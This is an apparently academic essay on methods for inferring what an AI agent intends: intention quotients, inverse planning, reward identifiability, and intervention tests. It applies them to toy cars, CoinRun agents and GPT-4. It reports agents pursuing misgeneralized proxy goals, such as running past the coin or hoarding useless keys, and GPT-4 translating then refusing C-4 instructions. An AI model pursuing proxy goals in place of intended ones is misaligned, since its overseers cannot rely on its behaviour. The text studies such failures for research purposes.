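The record of an accident is a sequence of states. The scope of agency for the sequence is the unweighted average of the scope at each state. The quotient for the sequence is the average of the quotient at each state, weighted by scope, so moments when the car could do little have little weight.

Suppose a car following "keep, brake" passes through "far" and "near, fast" and then hits the pedestrian. In "near, fast", the probability of a collision ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, a scope of 0.5. The car brakes there, which is the safest action, so its quotient is 0. For the whole record, the quotient is (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0)/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.23. A car following "keep, keep" would have a quotient of 1.

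To reach a verdict, the analyst chooses a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient and a minimum for the scope. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5, and then count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Everything else counts as insufficient evidence. The thesis calls these values reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is stricter in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

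It is unclear whether the average scope that must meet the minimum should include the collision state, and in this small example the choice changes the result. Once the collision has happened, its probability is 1 whatever the car does, so the scope of that last state is 0. Averaging over the two earlier states gives a scope of 0.65, enough for a verdict, but including the collision lowers it to 0.43, which is not enough. Cano Córdoba and colleagues formally define the record as ending in a target state, but describe the record in their traffic example as the states before the collision. Including the collision makes little difference to the average in a long record.

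### Adding nearby scenarios

If the evidence is insufficient, the method turns to similar scenarios. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call these counterfactual scenarios, although they change the circumstances, whereas a counterfactual in a structural causal model keeps the setting fixed. They suggest three ways to find them:

- An expert proposes questions, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, and translates each into a sequence of states.
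- A program varies selected state variables within set ranges. This requires a factored MDP.
- A program looks for sequences that stay within a certain distance of the original at every step. We can define such a distance from the transition probabilities alone, but it takes a lot of computation, and the results are harder to explain.

Each new sequence must be possible in the MDP and must end in a target state. The program adds scenarios in batches and averages the scores until they meet the thresholds or the number of scenarios reaches a limit. Because the program stops as soon as the thresholds are met, a score that fluctuates around 0.75 may cross it by chance. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would avoid this.

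The thesis changes which variables the program varies. In the 2023 paper, the program varied the "integral" variables, which could include the car's speed, and ignored "peripheral" ones, such as the positions of pedestrians behind the car. In the thesis, the program keeps the integral variables, which describe the events themselves, fixed and varies peripheral ones, such as the size of a puddle. This makes the question clearer, because the car and the pedestrian make the same movements in a slightly different world. The thesis also extends the averages from sequences to any set of states, such as all those near a wall, so an analyst can assess a policy before anything goes wrong.

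### The traffic study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car driving on a 60-metre street with a pedestrian crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view of the crossing, and part of the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but prefers to use the crossing and to avoid the car. The MDP has about 120,000 states. For comparison, the researchers allowed only policies that don't stop the car unless a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

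In the accident examined, the car had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, because on that road it could do little to cause or prevent the collision. The program therefore generated new scenarios, varying where the road was slippery and how much, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of a car, and whether the truck was there. With five extra scenarios, the average quotient was 0.78 and the average scope 0.33. With 20, they were 0.84 and 0.50, which was enough to classify the behaviour as intentional. This took a little over five minutes. The quotient was above its threshold from the first batch, so the verdict probably didn't depend on the program happening to stop at a favourable point.

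They then compared three cars in the same accident. The thesis explains how each was programmed:

| Car | Scenarios, including the accident | Average quotient | Average scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Insufficient evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

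The verdicts match the designs, and the original accident alone would not have been enough to tell the cars apart. But the researchers wrote all three policies and the accident by hand to illustrate the method. Cano Córdoba says that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same driving, which the study did not include. The formula for a collision also seems to contain a mistake. As printed in both the paper and the thesis, it holds whenever the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other either along the road or across it, but it would make more sense to require both.

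### A hurried car and a hostile car

The quotient measures how likely a policy makes an event, but a policy can make an event likely for reasons unrelated to that event. In the small example, a car that loses 1 for a collision and 1 each time it brakes never brakes. The policy avoids the braking penalty and isn't aimed at causing a collision, yet its quotient for colliding is 1, the highest possible.

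A hostile car gains 10 from a collision and doesn't mind braking. Like the hurried car, it keeps its speed throughout, and its quotient is also 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test separates the two. If the collision were equally likely whatever the cars did, the hostile car would lose nothing by braking, so it intends to hit the pedestrian. The hurried car would still lose by braking, so it does not intend the collision. The quotient can't distinguish them because it depends only on the policy and the MDP, which are the same for both cars.

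The quotient has the same defect in Bob's case. The payout and the loss of Alice's car both happen if he burns the garage, and neither happens if he doesn't. His scope of agency and his quotient are therefore 1 for each outcome, which by this measure is the strongest possible evidence that he intended to destroy the car. Ashton's "implicit aim" clause leads to the same wrong conclusion.

The quotient can give the two outcomes different scores only if some available policy brings about one without the other and the agent follows it. Suppose Bob could have pushed Alice's car out of the way before lighting the fire. If he moved it, he scores 1 for the payout and 0 for the car. If he left it there, he again scores 1 for both, whether he wanted it destroyed or was just too lazy to move it.

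Cano Córdoba associates negligence and recklessness with quotients in the middle of the range, on the reasoning that a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian will wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver pays no attention to where the pedestrian is. This fits the study, where the car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53. But the hurried car in the small example scores 1, because no available plan is more dangerous than ignoring the pedestrian. If it could also steer at the pedestrian and be certain of a hit, keeping its speed would score 0.8, still above the upper threshold. A reckless driver therefore gets a middling score only if the model contains policies that are much more dangerous.

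### Beliefs, avoidance and commitment

Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe their results as "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour, mainly because the MDP does not contain the agent's beliefs. The thesis illustrates this with a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car accelerates to 80 kilometres an hour wherever the limit is 30 and shows evidence of intentional speeding only there, although it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users this car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. This equivalence shows that the car is dangerous, which is a good reason to take it off the road, but it does not show that the car intended to speed.

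The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, while the scope stays the same. A car that follows "keep, brake" therefore scores 0.375 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.625 for not hitting them. Because the two quotients sum to 1, indifference has no separate score. A car that tossed a coin at each step would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.375 and score about 0.47 for hitting them, in the same middle range as a car that cares about both safety and speed.

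The thesis also defines commitment. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the record onwards, its quotient stays above a high threshold whenever the outcome is still open. The outcome stops being open when it is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so a committed agent may give up a hopeless goal or turn to something else once it has succeeded. As written, however, the definition counts every agent in a collision record as committed, because we can choose the collision as the starting point. The outcome is no longer open from then on, so the threshold never applies. The definition must also require that the outcome still be open at the starting point. The "keep, brake" car would then fail, because its quotient in "near, fast" is 0, and the "keep, keep" car would pass.

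### Comparing rival goals

The quotient tests one event at a time. Bayesian inverse planning compares several possible goals and asks which of them best explains the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before we see the actions. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would take those actions.

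Suppose Bob burns his garage on a night when Alice's car is parked on another street. He would do this with probability 0.9 if he wanted the insurance money, and with probability 0.1 if he wanted to destroy the car. With equal priors, the probability that he wanted the money is 0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the probability that he wanted to destroy the car is 0.1. The intention quotient for the car is undefined because Bob's scope of agency over it is 0.

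If the car is next to the garage, both goals make the fire equally likely, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 each. Someone who thinks that only one arsonist in a hundred is after a neighbour's car will still think so after the fire. Inverse planning doesn't solve the original problem, but it leaves both goals possible, whereas the quotient gives a score of 1.

To get the likelihoods, Baker and colleagues model the agent as a noisy planner in an MDP. A goal is a state to reach, and each step carries a penalty until the agent gets there. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), the formula MacDermott and colleagues later used to measure goal-directedness. We can apply it, with β = 1, to a car moving fast near a pedestrian. The hurried car loses 1 each time it brakes and 1 for a collision. The careful car loses 1 for braking and 10 for a collision, and the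 hostile car gains 10 from a collision.

| Car | Value of braking | Value of keeping speed | Probability of keeping speed | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior if 1 car in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −4 | −8 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Hurried | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Hostile | 3 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.003 |

In the last column, the other two types are equally common. If the car keeps its speed, we can almost rule out that it is careful, but whether we judge it hurried or hostile depends heavily on the prior. With equal priors, hostile is more likely, only because the hostile car has a stronger preference and makes fewer mistakes.

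Once we have probabilities for the goals, we can predict new actions by averaging over them. Suppose Bob also owns an uninsured garage and Alice parks her next car beside it. He would burn the garage with probability 0.1 if he wants money and 0.9 if he wants to destroy the car. If those goals have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted probability that he burns it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an earlier version of the model that already predicted how an agent would act when obstacles changed. The goal can also concern someone else's success. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to several agents to infer whether one of them is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box.

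### How people infer goals

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. The researchers built a model for each explanation. In the first, the goal stays fixed and noise accounts for any detour. In the second, the goal can change after each step with some probability. In the third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple rule based only on the latest step, in which the goal is whichever object the agent has just moved towards.

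In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid containing three marked objects, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the objects. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived, and participants then chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were by comparison.

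Participants were usually unsure at first and became more confident as the alien moved. If it had to go around a solid wall to reach either A or B, they rated the two about equally until it passed the wall and turned towards one of them. If the wall had a gap and the alien went around anyway, they rated B much lower while it was still on its way, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

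We can see why with some invented distances. Suppose that both routes to A are equally long and that going around adds two squares to the route to B. With β at 2, an alien heading for A goes around with probability 0.5, and one heading for B with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the alien go around lowers the probability of B from 0.5 to about 0.03.

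The model with changing goals explained the participants' judgements best. This suggests that people consider the whole path but give less weight to its earlier parts. In the other two experiments, participants judged the alien's goal at an earlier point in its path and predicted where it would go next. Baker and colleagues take the three experiments together as quantitative evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way. But participants knew from the cover story that the dot was an agent, and they could see every possible goal on the screen. An investigator who examines a car's log has to establish that the car is an agent and guess what its possible goals were.

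### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches among all reward functions, rather than a list of goals, for one that explains the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method in 2000. They also pointed out that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour, a problem that has occupied the field since. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

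That rule gives a single answer without evidence that it is the right one. Suppose our car always brakes twice, and the costs of braking and of a collision can each be anything from 0 to 1. "Brake, brake" beats the next best plan by the widest margin when a collision costs 1 and braking costs 0. We would conclude that the car doesn't mind braking, but a car that dislikes braking also brakes twice if a collision costs more than 10/3 times as much as braking.

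Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. One such change is potential shaping, which was already known to preserve optimal policies. We give each state a number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. If γ is 1 and Φ is 5 for "near, slow" and 0 elsewhere, the car gains an extra 5 when it slows down near the pedestrian and loses 5 at the next step. Every plan's total stays the same, so we can't tell from the car's driving whether it values being slow near pedestrians.

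Another change to the reward matters more for judging intention. If the reward can depend on the next state, only its average over the possible next states affects behaviour. With a penalty of 10 for a collision, keeping speed is worth −8 to a fast car. It is also worth −8 if the only penalty is 40 for missing the pedestrian after keeping speed, since 0.2 × (−40) = −8. Similarly, braking is worth −4 if the only penalty is about 5.71 for missing the pedestrian after braking. The car therefore drives the same way whether its reward penalises hitting pedestrians or missing them.

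This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. But the ambiguity matters when we judge intention, because we already have the policy and want to know what the agent valued.

The ambiguity also matters if the road changes. Suppose a wider lane reduces the probability that a fast car hits someone if it keeps its speed, from 0.8 to 0.2, while braking is as risky as before. With the ordinary penalties, keeping speed is now worth −2, which is better than −4 for braking. With the strange penalties, keeping speed is worth 0.8 × (−40) = −32, so the car brakes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if transitions differ in the new environment, data from the old one may place no constraint on the expected reward for the affected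 actions.

### What narrows the choice

The strange penalties work only if a miss costs 40 after one action and 5.71 after another. We could rule this out by assuming that hitting or missing the pedestrian is worth the same to the car however it was driving. Mistakes then become useful, because a car that chooses noisily reveals how much better one action is than another. Suppose β is 1 and the car brakes 98.2 per cent of the time in "near, fast" and 95.3 per cent of the time in "near, slow". By the formula for noisy choice, braking is better by 4 in the first state and by 3 in the second. If *b* is the cost of braking and *d* is how much better a miss is than a hit, then:

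Near, fast: (0.8 − 0.3) × *d* − *b* = 4
Near, slow: (0.4 − 0) × *d* − *b* = 3

The solution is *d* = 10 and *b* = 1, which are the true values. If β were really 0.5, both would double, but a collision would still be ten times as bad as braking.

Without the assumption about hits and misses, according to Skalse and colleagues, a noisy policy with a known β determines the reward only up to potential shaping and the averaging over next states. This narrows down the reward much more than an optimal policy does, but only if the mistakes follow the formula. If a car's mistakes followed some other pattern, we would infer the wrong reward, and more data would make us more confident in it.

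We can also ask someone to compare short sequences of events. If they always prefer one braking to one collision, we learn only that a collision is worse. If they choose the braking 95 per cent of the time and β is 1, the difference in reward is ln 19, or about 2.9, so if braking has a penalty of 1, a collision has a penalty of about 3.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible sequences, including very short ones, determine the reward for every move that can occur. Comparisons without noise reveal less because they give only an order. Bob could answer such questions, but he would have a motive to lie. Engineers who train a machine usually ask human judges instead, and the answers reveal what the judges value.

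Combining two sources of data helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves open. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest using data from several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that if we could watch an optimal agent in environments with every possible set of transition probabilities, we could determine its reward up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

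### When the agent may be irrational

All of these methods assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, though perhaps with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They separate a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases the agent has. They show that every policy is compatible with every reward, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward.

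For the car that nearly always brakes, this allows several explanations:

- It has no preferences and simply follows its policy.
- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment.
- It wants to avoid the pedestrian and is good at it.
- It wants to hit the pedestrian and reliably does the opposite of what would help.

The last explanation corresponds to a β of −1 in the two equations above. Both right-hand sides become negative, and the solution is *d* = −10 and *b* = −1.

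Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a policy doesn't help to identify the agent's intention. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that already contains the policy needs very little extra code to describe an agent that wants to do whatever it does, so this explanation is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and takes only two negations, so the same behavior can be explained about equally simply as that of a competent driver or of a would-be killer who is perfectly incompetent.

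They also conjecture that a realistic account of a human being is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must include many specific biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the realistic account is a single symbol.

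Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Baker and colleagues' model contains two, that agents take fairly efficient routes and that their goals seldom change. Even a weak assumption of competence rules out the hypothesis that a driver who always brakes is trying to kill.

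Systematic errors are harder, because the assumption of competence is then partly false. A car that misreads 30 signs as 80 looks like a competent car that enjoys speeding. We can compare the two explanations by watching the car where the limit is 50. If it would keep to that limit with probability 0.9 if it misreads 30 signs and 0.1 if it enjoys speeding, then seeing it do so on one such road shifts equal odds to 9 to 1 in favour of misreading. But a car that enjoys speeding only where the limit is 30 would behave the same way on both kinds of road as the car that misreads signs, and we can reject that explanation only because it is an odd thing to want.

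## Changing the environment to find out what an agent intends

An experiment can sometimes show whether a car that keeps its speed near a pedestrian is in a hurry or trying to hit them, which its driving record may not reveal. If the chance of a collision no longer depended on how the car drove, only a car in a hurry would still have a reason to keep its speed. Ward and colleagues base a test of intention on this idea. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy, without needing to know its utility function.

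### From interventions to policies

To run the test, we have to know what the agent would do in several versions of its environment. Ward and colleagues represent this with a "policy oracle", written Γ, which takes an intervention and gives the policy the agent would follow after it. For Bob, who values the insurance money at 10 and loses 2 by burning the garage, Γ looks like this:

| Intervention | Burning is worth | Leaving it alone is worth | Policy given by Γ |
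|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | Burn |
| Insurer pays in any case | 8 | 10 | Leave alone |
| Alice's car is lost in any case | 8 | 0 | Burn |

An observer who sees only the last column can tell that Bob burns the garage to get the payout, not to get rid of the car.

In the formal definition, *M* is the model of the real environment and π is the agent's policy in it. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome of a variable *O* in a setting *e* if we can choose a set of variables that includes *O*, and settings for each of them (including *e* for *O*), such that

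Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with those variables fixed as under π in the chosen settings)

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. This is the belief-based definition with an observed change of policy in place of the comparison of expected utilities.

Each candidate set now needs its own experiment, and Ward and colleagues accept that trying every set is impractical. The most they conclude from an agent carrying on when one outcome is guaranteed is that the outcome was not a sufficient reason. Even that wording is misleading if Louis would plant his bomb for either of two deaths. Each death is a sufficient reason, but he still plants the bomb when one is guaranteed because the other is reason enough. An unchanged policy shows that the agent's other reasons were enough without the guaranteed outcome.

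### When behaviour and belief agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test and the belief-based definition give the same result under two conditions. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning it maximises expected utility after every intervention. If π is tied with an alternative, the agent must also choose the alternative.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under π doesn't change the expected utility of π, because those outcomes would have happened anyway. If the agent then switches to another policy, π′, it must be at least as good as π with the outcomes fixed, because the agent is optimal. This is what the belief-based definition requires. Conversely, suppose the belief-based definition holds, so that fixing the outcomes makes π′ at least as good as π. If π′ is better, an optimal agent has to abandon π, and if the two are equal, the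 second condition makes it switch.

The hostile car shows why the second condition is needed. It gains 10 from a collision and loses nothing by braking, so keeping its speed throughout is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If a collision has probability 0.8 whatever the car does, every plan is worth 8. The car intends the collision by the belief-based definition, but it might keep its speed out of habit, and an observer would see no change in its behavior. An experimenter could break the tie by adding a small fuel penalty whenever the car keeps its speed. The hostile car would then brake, while the hurried car, which loses 1 by braking, would not.

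The recommender that shows everyone addictive content violates this condition from the start, because matching users' preferences would do just as well. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when comparing those two policies.

The first condition is more demanding, because an agent can be optimal after every intervention only if it knows about each one and understands its effects. Suppose we tell Bob that the insurer will pay him in any case, and he believes us with probability *q*. Leaving the garage alone is worth 10*q* to him, and burning it is still worth 8. He leaves it alone only if *q* is above 0.8. If he is 70 per cent convinced, he still burns the garage, and we wrongly conclude that he wasn't after the money.

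Without these conditions, the test can also lead us to attribute intentions too easily. A lamp with a light sensor switches on at dusk. If we guarantee that the street is bright, the lamp stays off, so by the behavioural definition it intends to light the street. Yet, like the thermostat with a cooler, the lamp would still switch on at dusk if doing so made the street darker. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may cover any system that adapts to interventions, and say that it suits systems better the more closely they resemble utility maximisers. We therefore need evidence that something is an agent before we use its reactions to judge what it intends.

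### The agent that ran past the coin

Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the game. When they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

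The researchers knew the reward exactly, but this didn't tell them what the agent would pursue, because moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, they then made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. This part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a claim about "the agent's goal" has to specify which part it refers to.

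The agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get the coin and that the one trained with a fixed coin did not.

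The proportion of coins an agent collects would be a poor guide to whether it intends to collect them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of these levels, but a simple program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. They also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

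The agent may also have been unable to perceive the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that treated the coin as invisible, so the coin may have had a slight effect on it. An agent that can't perceive the coin doesn't intend to get it, but we can't infer from its unchanged policy whether it would want the coin if it could perceive it.

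### Does moving the coin guarantee it?

A guaranteed outcome happens whatever the agent does. Moving the coin doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, because the agent still has to touch it. Ward and colleagues describe the coin as placed directly in front of the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues report random locations. The difference matters, because an agent that only wants to go right would also collect a coin that blocked its path:

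| Change to the level | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin off the usual route | Goes to the coin | Goes right |
| Coin blocking the path | Touches it, and the game ends | Touches it, and the game ends |
| Coin handed over, and the game continues | Has no reason to go right | Goes right |

Only the last change guarantees an outcome. The first does almost the opposite, since it makes the old policy less likely to get the coin. It resembles the test for finding agents, in which we change what actions lead to and see whether the system adapts. It still gives good evidence, because an agent that could see the coin and wanted it would have changed course, but the definition of behavioural intention requires a different kind of evidence.

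Giving the agent the coin would require new rules, because the game normally ends at that point. The agent would then be in a situation it had never met in training, and might move right because it had learned nothing else. An agent that wanted only the coin would also be indifferent about what to do next, so the experimenter would need to add a small penalty for each step.

It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A trained network is a function from the picture on the screen to an action, and that function stays the same when the coin moves. Ward and colleagues look at whether the agent's behaviour changes. We could instead train a new agent in the changed game, but that would test the training process, just as asking how designers would have built a thermostat for a cooler tests the designers.

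We can test whether an agent pursues something only as a means by making it useless and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a useless key, which is a milder case of the same behavior.

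### Four prompts for GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They treat a prompt as the environment and an added sentence as the intervention, and they count the policy as changed if the reply differs in meaning. They present these tests as demonstrations. Each is a short exchange with GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

In one example, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 says they should chew an aspirin unless they are allergic to it. Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical attention. Their table lists a slightly different intended outcome, that the ambulance is on its way. The added sentence guarantees both outcomes, so we can't tell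 from this test which one GPT-4 intended.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. The apple case strengthens the experiment by showing that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting whenever the user names a fruit. In a third version, the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it went back to prompting for "banana", as we would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

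The banana results are probably the clearest of the four, but they depend on a goal that the researchers supplied, which had a built-in stopping point. A short program that sent hints until the word "banana" appeared would pass the same test.

The fourth demonstration is the translation case, in which GPT-4 refused to translate the French instructions once the user claimed to know already how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two readings of the refusal. If GPT-4 hadn't recognised the instructions at first, the test's conclusion is wrong. If it had, and the new wording changed how it balanced its aims, the conclusion may be right. On either reading, the added sentence didn't just guarantee an outcome.

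### What else a guarantee changes

An agent can react to a guarantee only if it knows about it, so when we guarantee an outcome we also have to inform the agent. With a language model, we usually do this in the same prompt that sets its task. Besides fixing the outcome, the added sentence can change what the model believes about the situation, what it thinks the user wants and how it balances its aims.

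The translation case combines two changes, since the new sentence names C-4 and also says that the user already has the knowledge. Ward and colleagues report only two of the four possible combinations:

| | User doesn't claim to know | User claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| C-4 not named | Translates | Not reported |
| C-4 named | Not reported | Refuses |

Testing the other two combinations would help explain the refusal. For the top right, the user could say "I already know everything in this text." For the bottom left, the user could ask for a translation of some instructions for making C-4. If GPT-4 translated in the first case and refused in the second, it was reacting to the name. If it refused in the first and translated in the second, it was reacting to the claim that the user already knew, as the test assumes. The name seems more likely, because a translation does less harm if the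 user already knows what it contains. The claim alone should therefore have made a cautious model less inclined to refuse.

To decide between the two readings, we could ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text describes. If it couldn't answer, it probably hadn't recognised the instructions. A correct answer would support the second reading, although a model may recognise something when asked about it and still overlook it while translating.

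The heart attack case needs a different control. Someone who says that an ambulance is coming also implies that they have taken the symptoms seriously and perhaps spoken to a medical professional. We could separate that information from the ambulance by telling GPT-4 that a doctor on the phone suspects a heart attack but nobody has called an ambulance. If GPT-4 then recommended aspirin as readily as before, the medical information would explain its change of advice. If it went back to urging the user to call for help, that would strengthen the explanation that it intended the user to get help.

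The test also needs to be repeated, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose hypothetically that GPT-4 hints at bananas in 90 of 100 conversations when the user mentions no fruit, in 85 when the user suggests an apple, and in 5 when the user suggests a banana. About 5 points of the 85-point drop then come from mentioning any fruit, and the other 80 come from mentioning a banana in particular. Rewording each sentence in several ways would show whether the result depended on a particular phrase.

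For an agent that uses tools, an experimenter can avoid announcing the guarantee. If the agent's task is to produce a report, for example, the experimenter could put a finished copy in the folder where the agent will look. The agent still learns something new, but its goal is less likely to change because the user's instructions stay the same. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent had opened the folder.

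### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is roughly a robustly optimal agent and therefore has a roughly correct causal model of its environment. They rely on *Robust agents learn causal world models*, in which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well enough to changes must have learned how its environment works. Richens and Everitt assume we know the agent's utility function and its best policy after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. From this information, we can almost always work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors are small and grow in proportion to its shortfall.

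The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a pedestrian is around the corner and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. We tell it that we will clear the street with probability *m*. If the original probability of a pedestrian is *p*, the new probability is (1 − *m*)*p*, and the agent should bet on a pedestrian as long as this is above 0.5. If it switches when *m* reaches 0.375, then *p* is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We then make it rain and repeat the experiment. If the agent switches when *m* reaches 1/6, then *p* in the rain is 0.6, so its policy reflects an effect of rain on pedestrians.

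The proof of the 2024 result assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that its utility depends on. A bet on pedestrians meets this condition because it doesn't move them, but Bob's fire and every ordinary Markov decision process violate it. By Ward and colleagues' theorem about diagrams, an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The 2024 result therefore covers only cases in which the agent can intend nothing except its own utility. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

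Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent's success probability must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal up to depth *n*. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

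√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

A fast car that keeps its speed hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8. For this probability and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.084 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.042 if it can handle goals of depth 201.

We get the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, in a simulator that resets after each run, the agent tries keeping its speed ten times. Before it starts, it can either sound its horn and aim for at most *k* collisions, or flash its lights and aim for more than *k*. If the collision probability is 0.8, the probability of more than seven collisions is 0.68, but the probability of more than eight is only 0.38. An optimal agent therefore flashes its lights when *k* is 7 and sounds its horn when *k* is 8. Because it switches at 8 out of 10, our estimate is 0.8.

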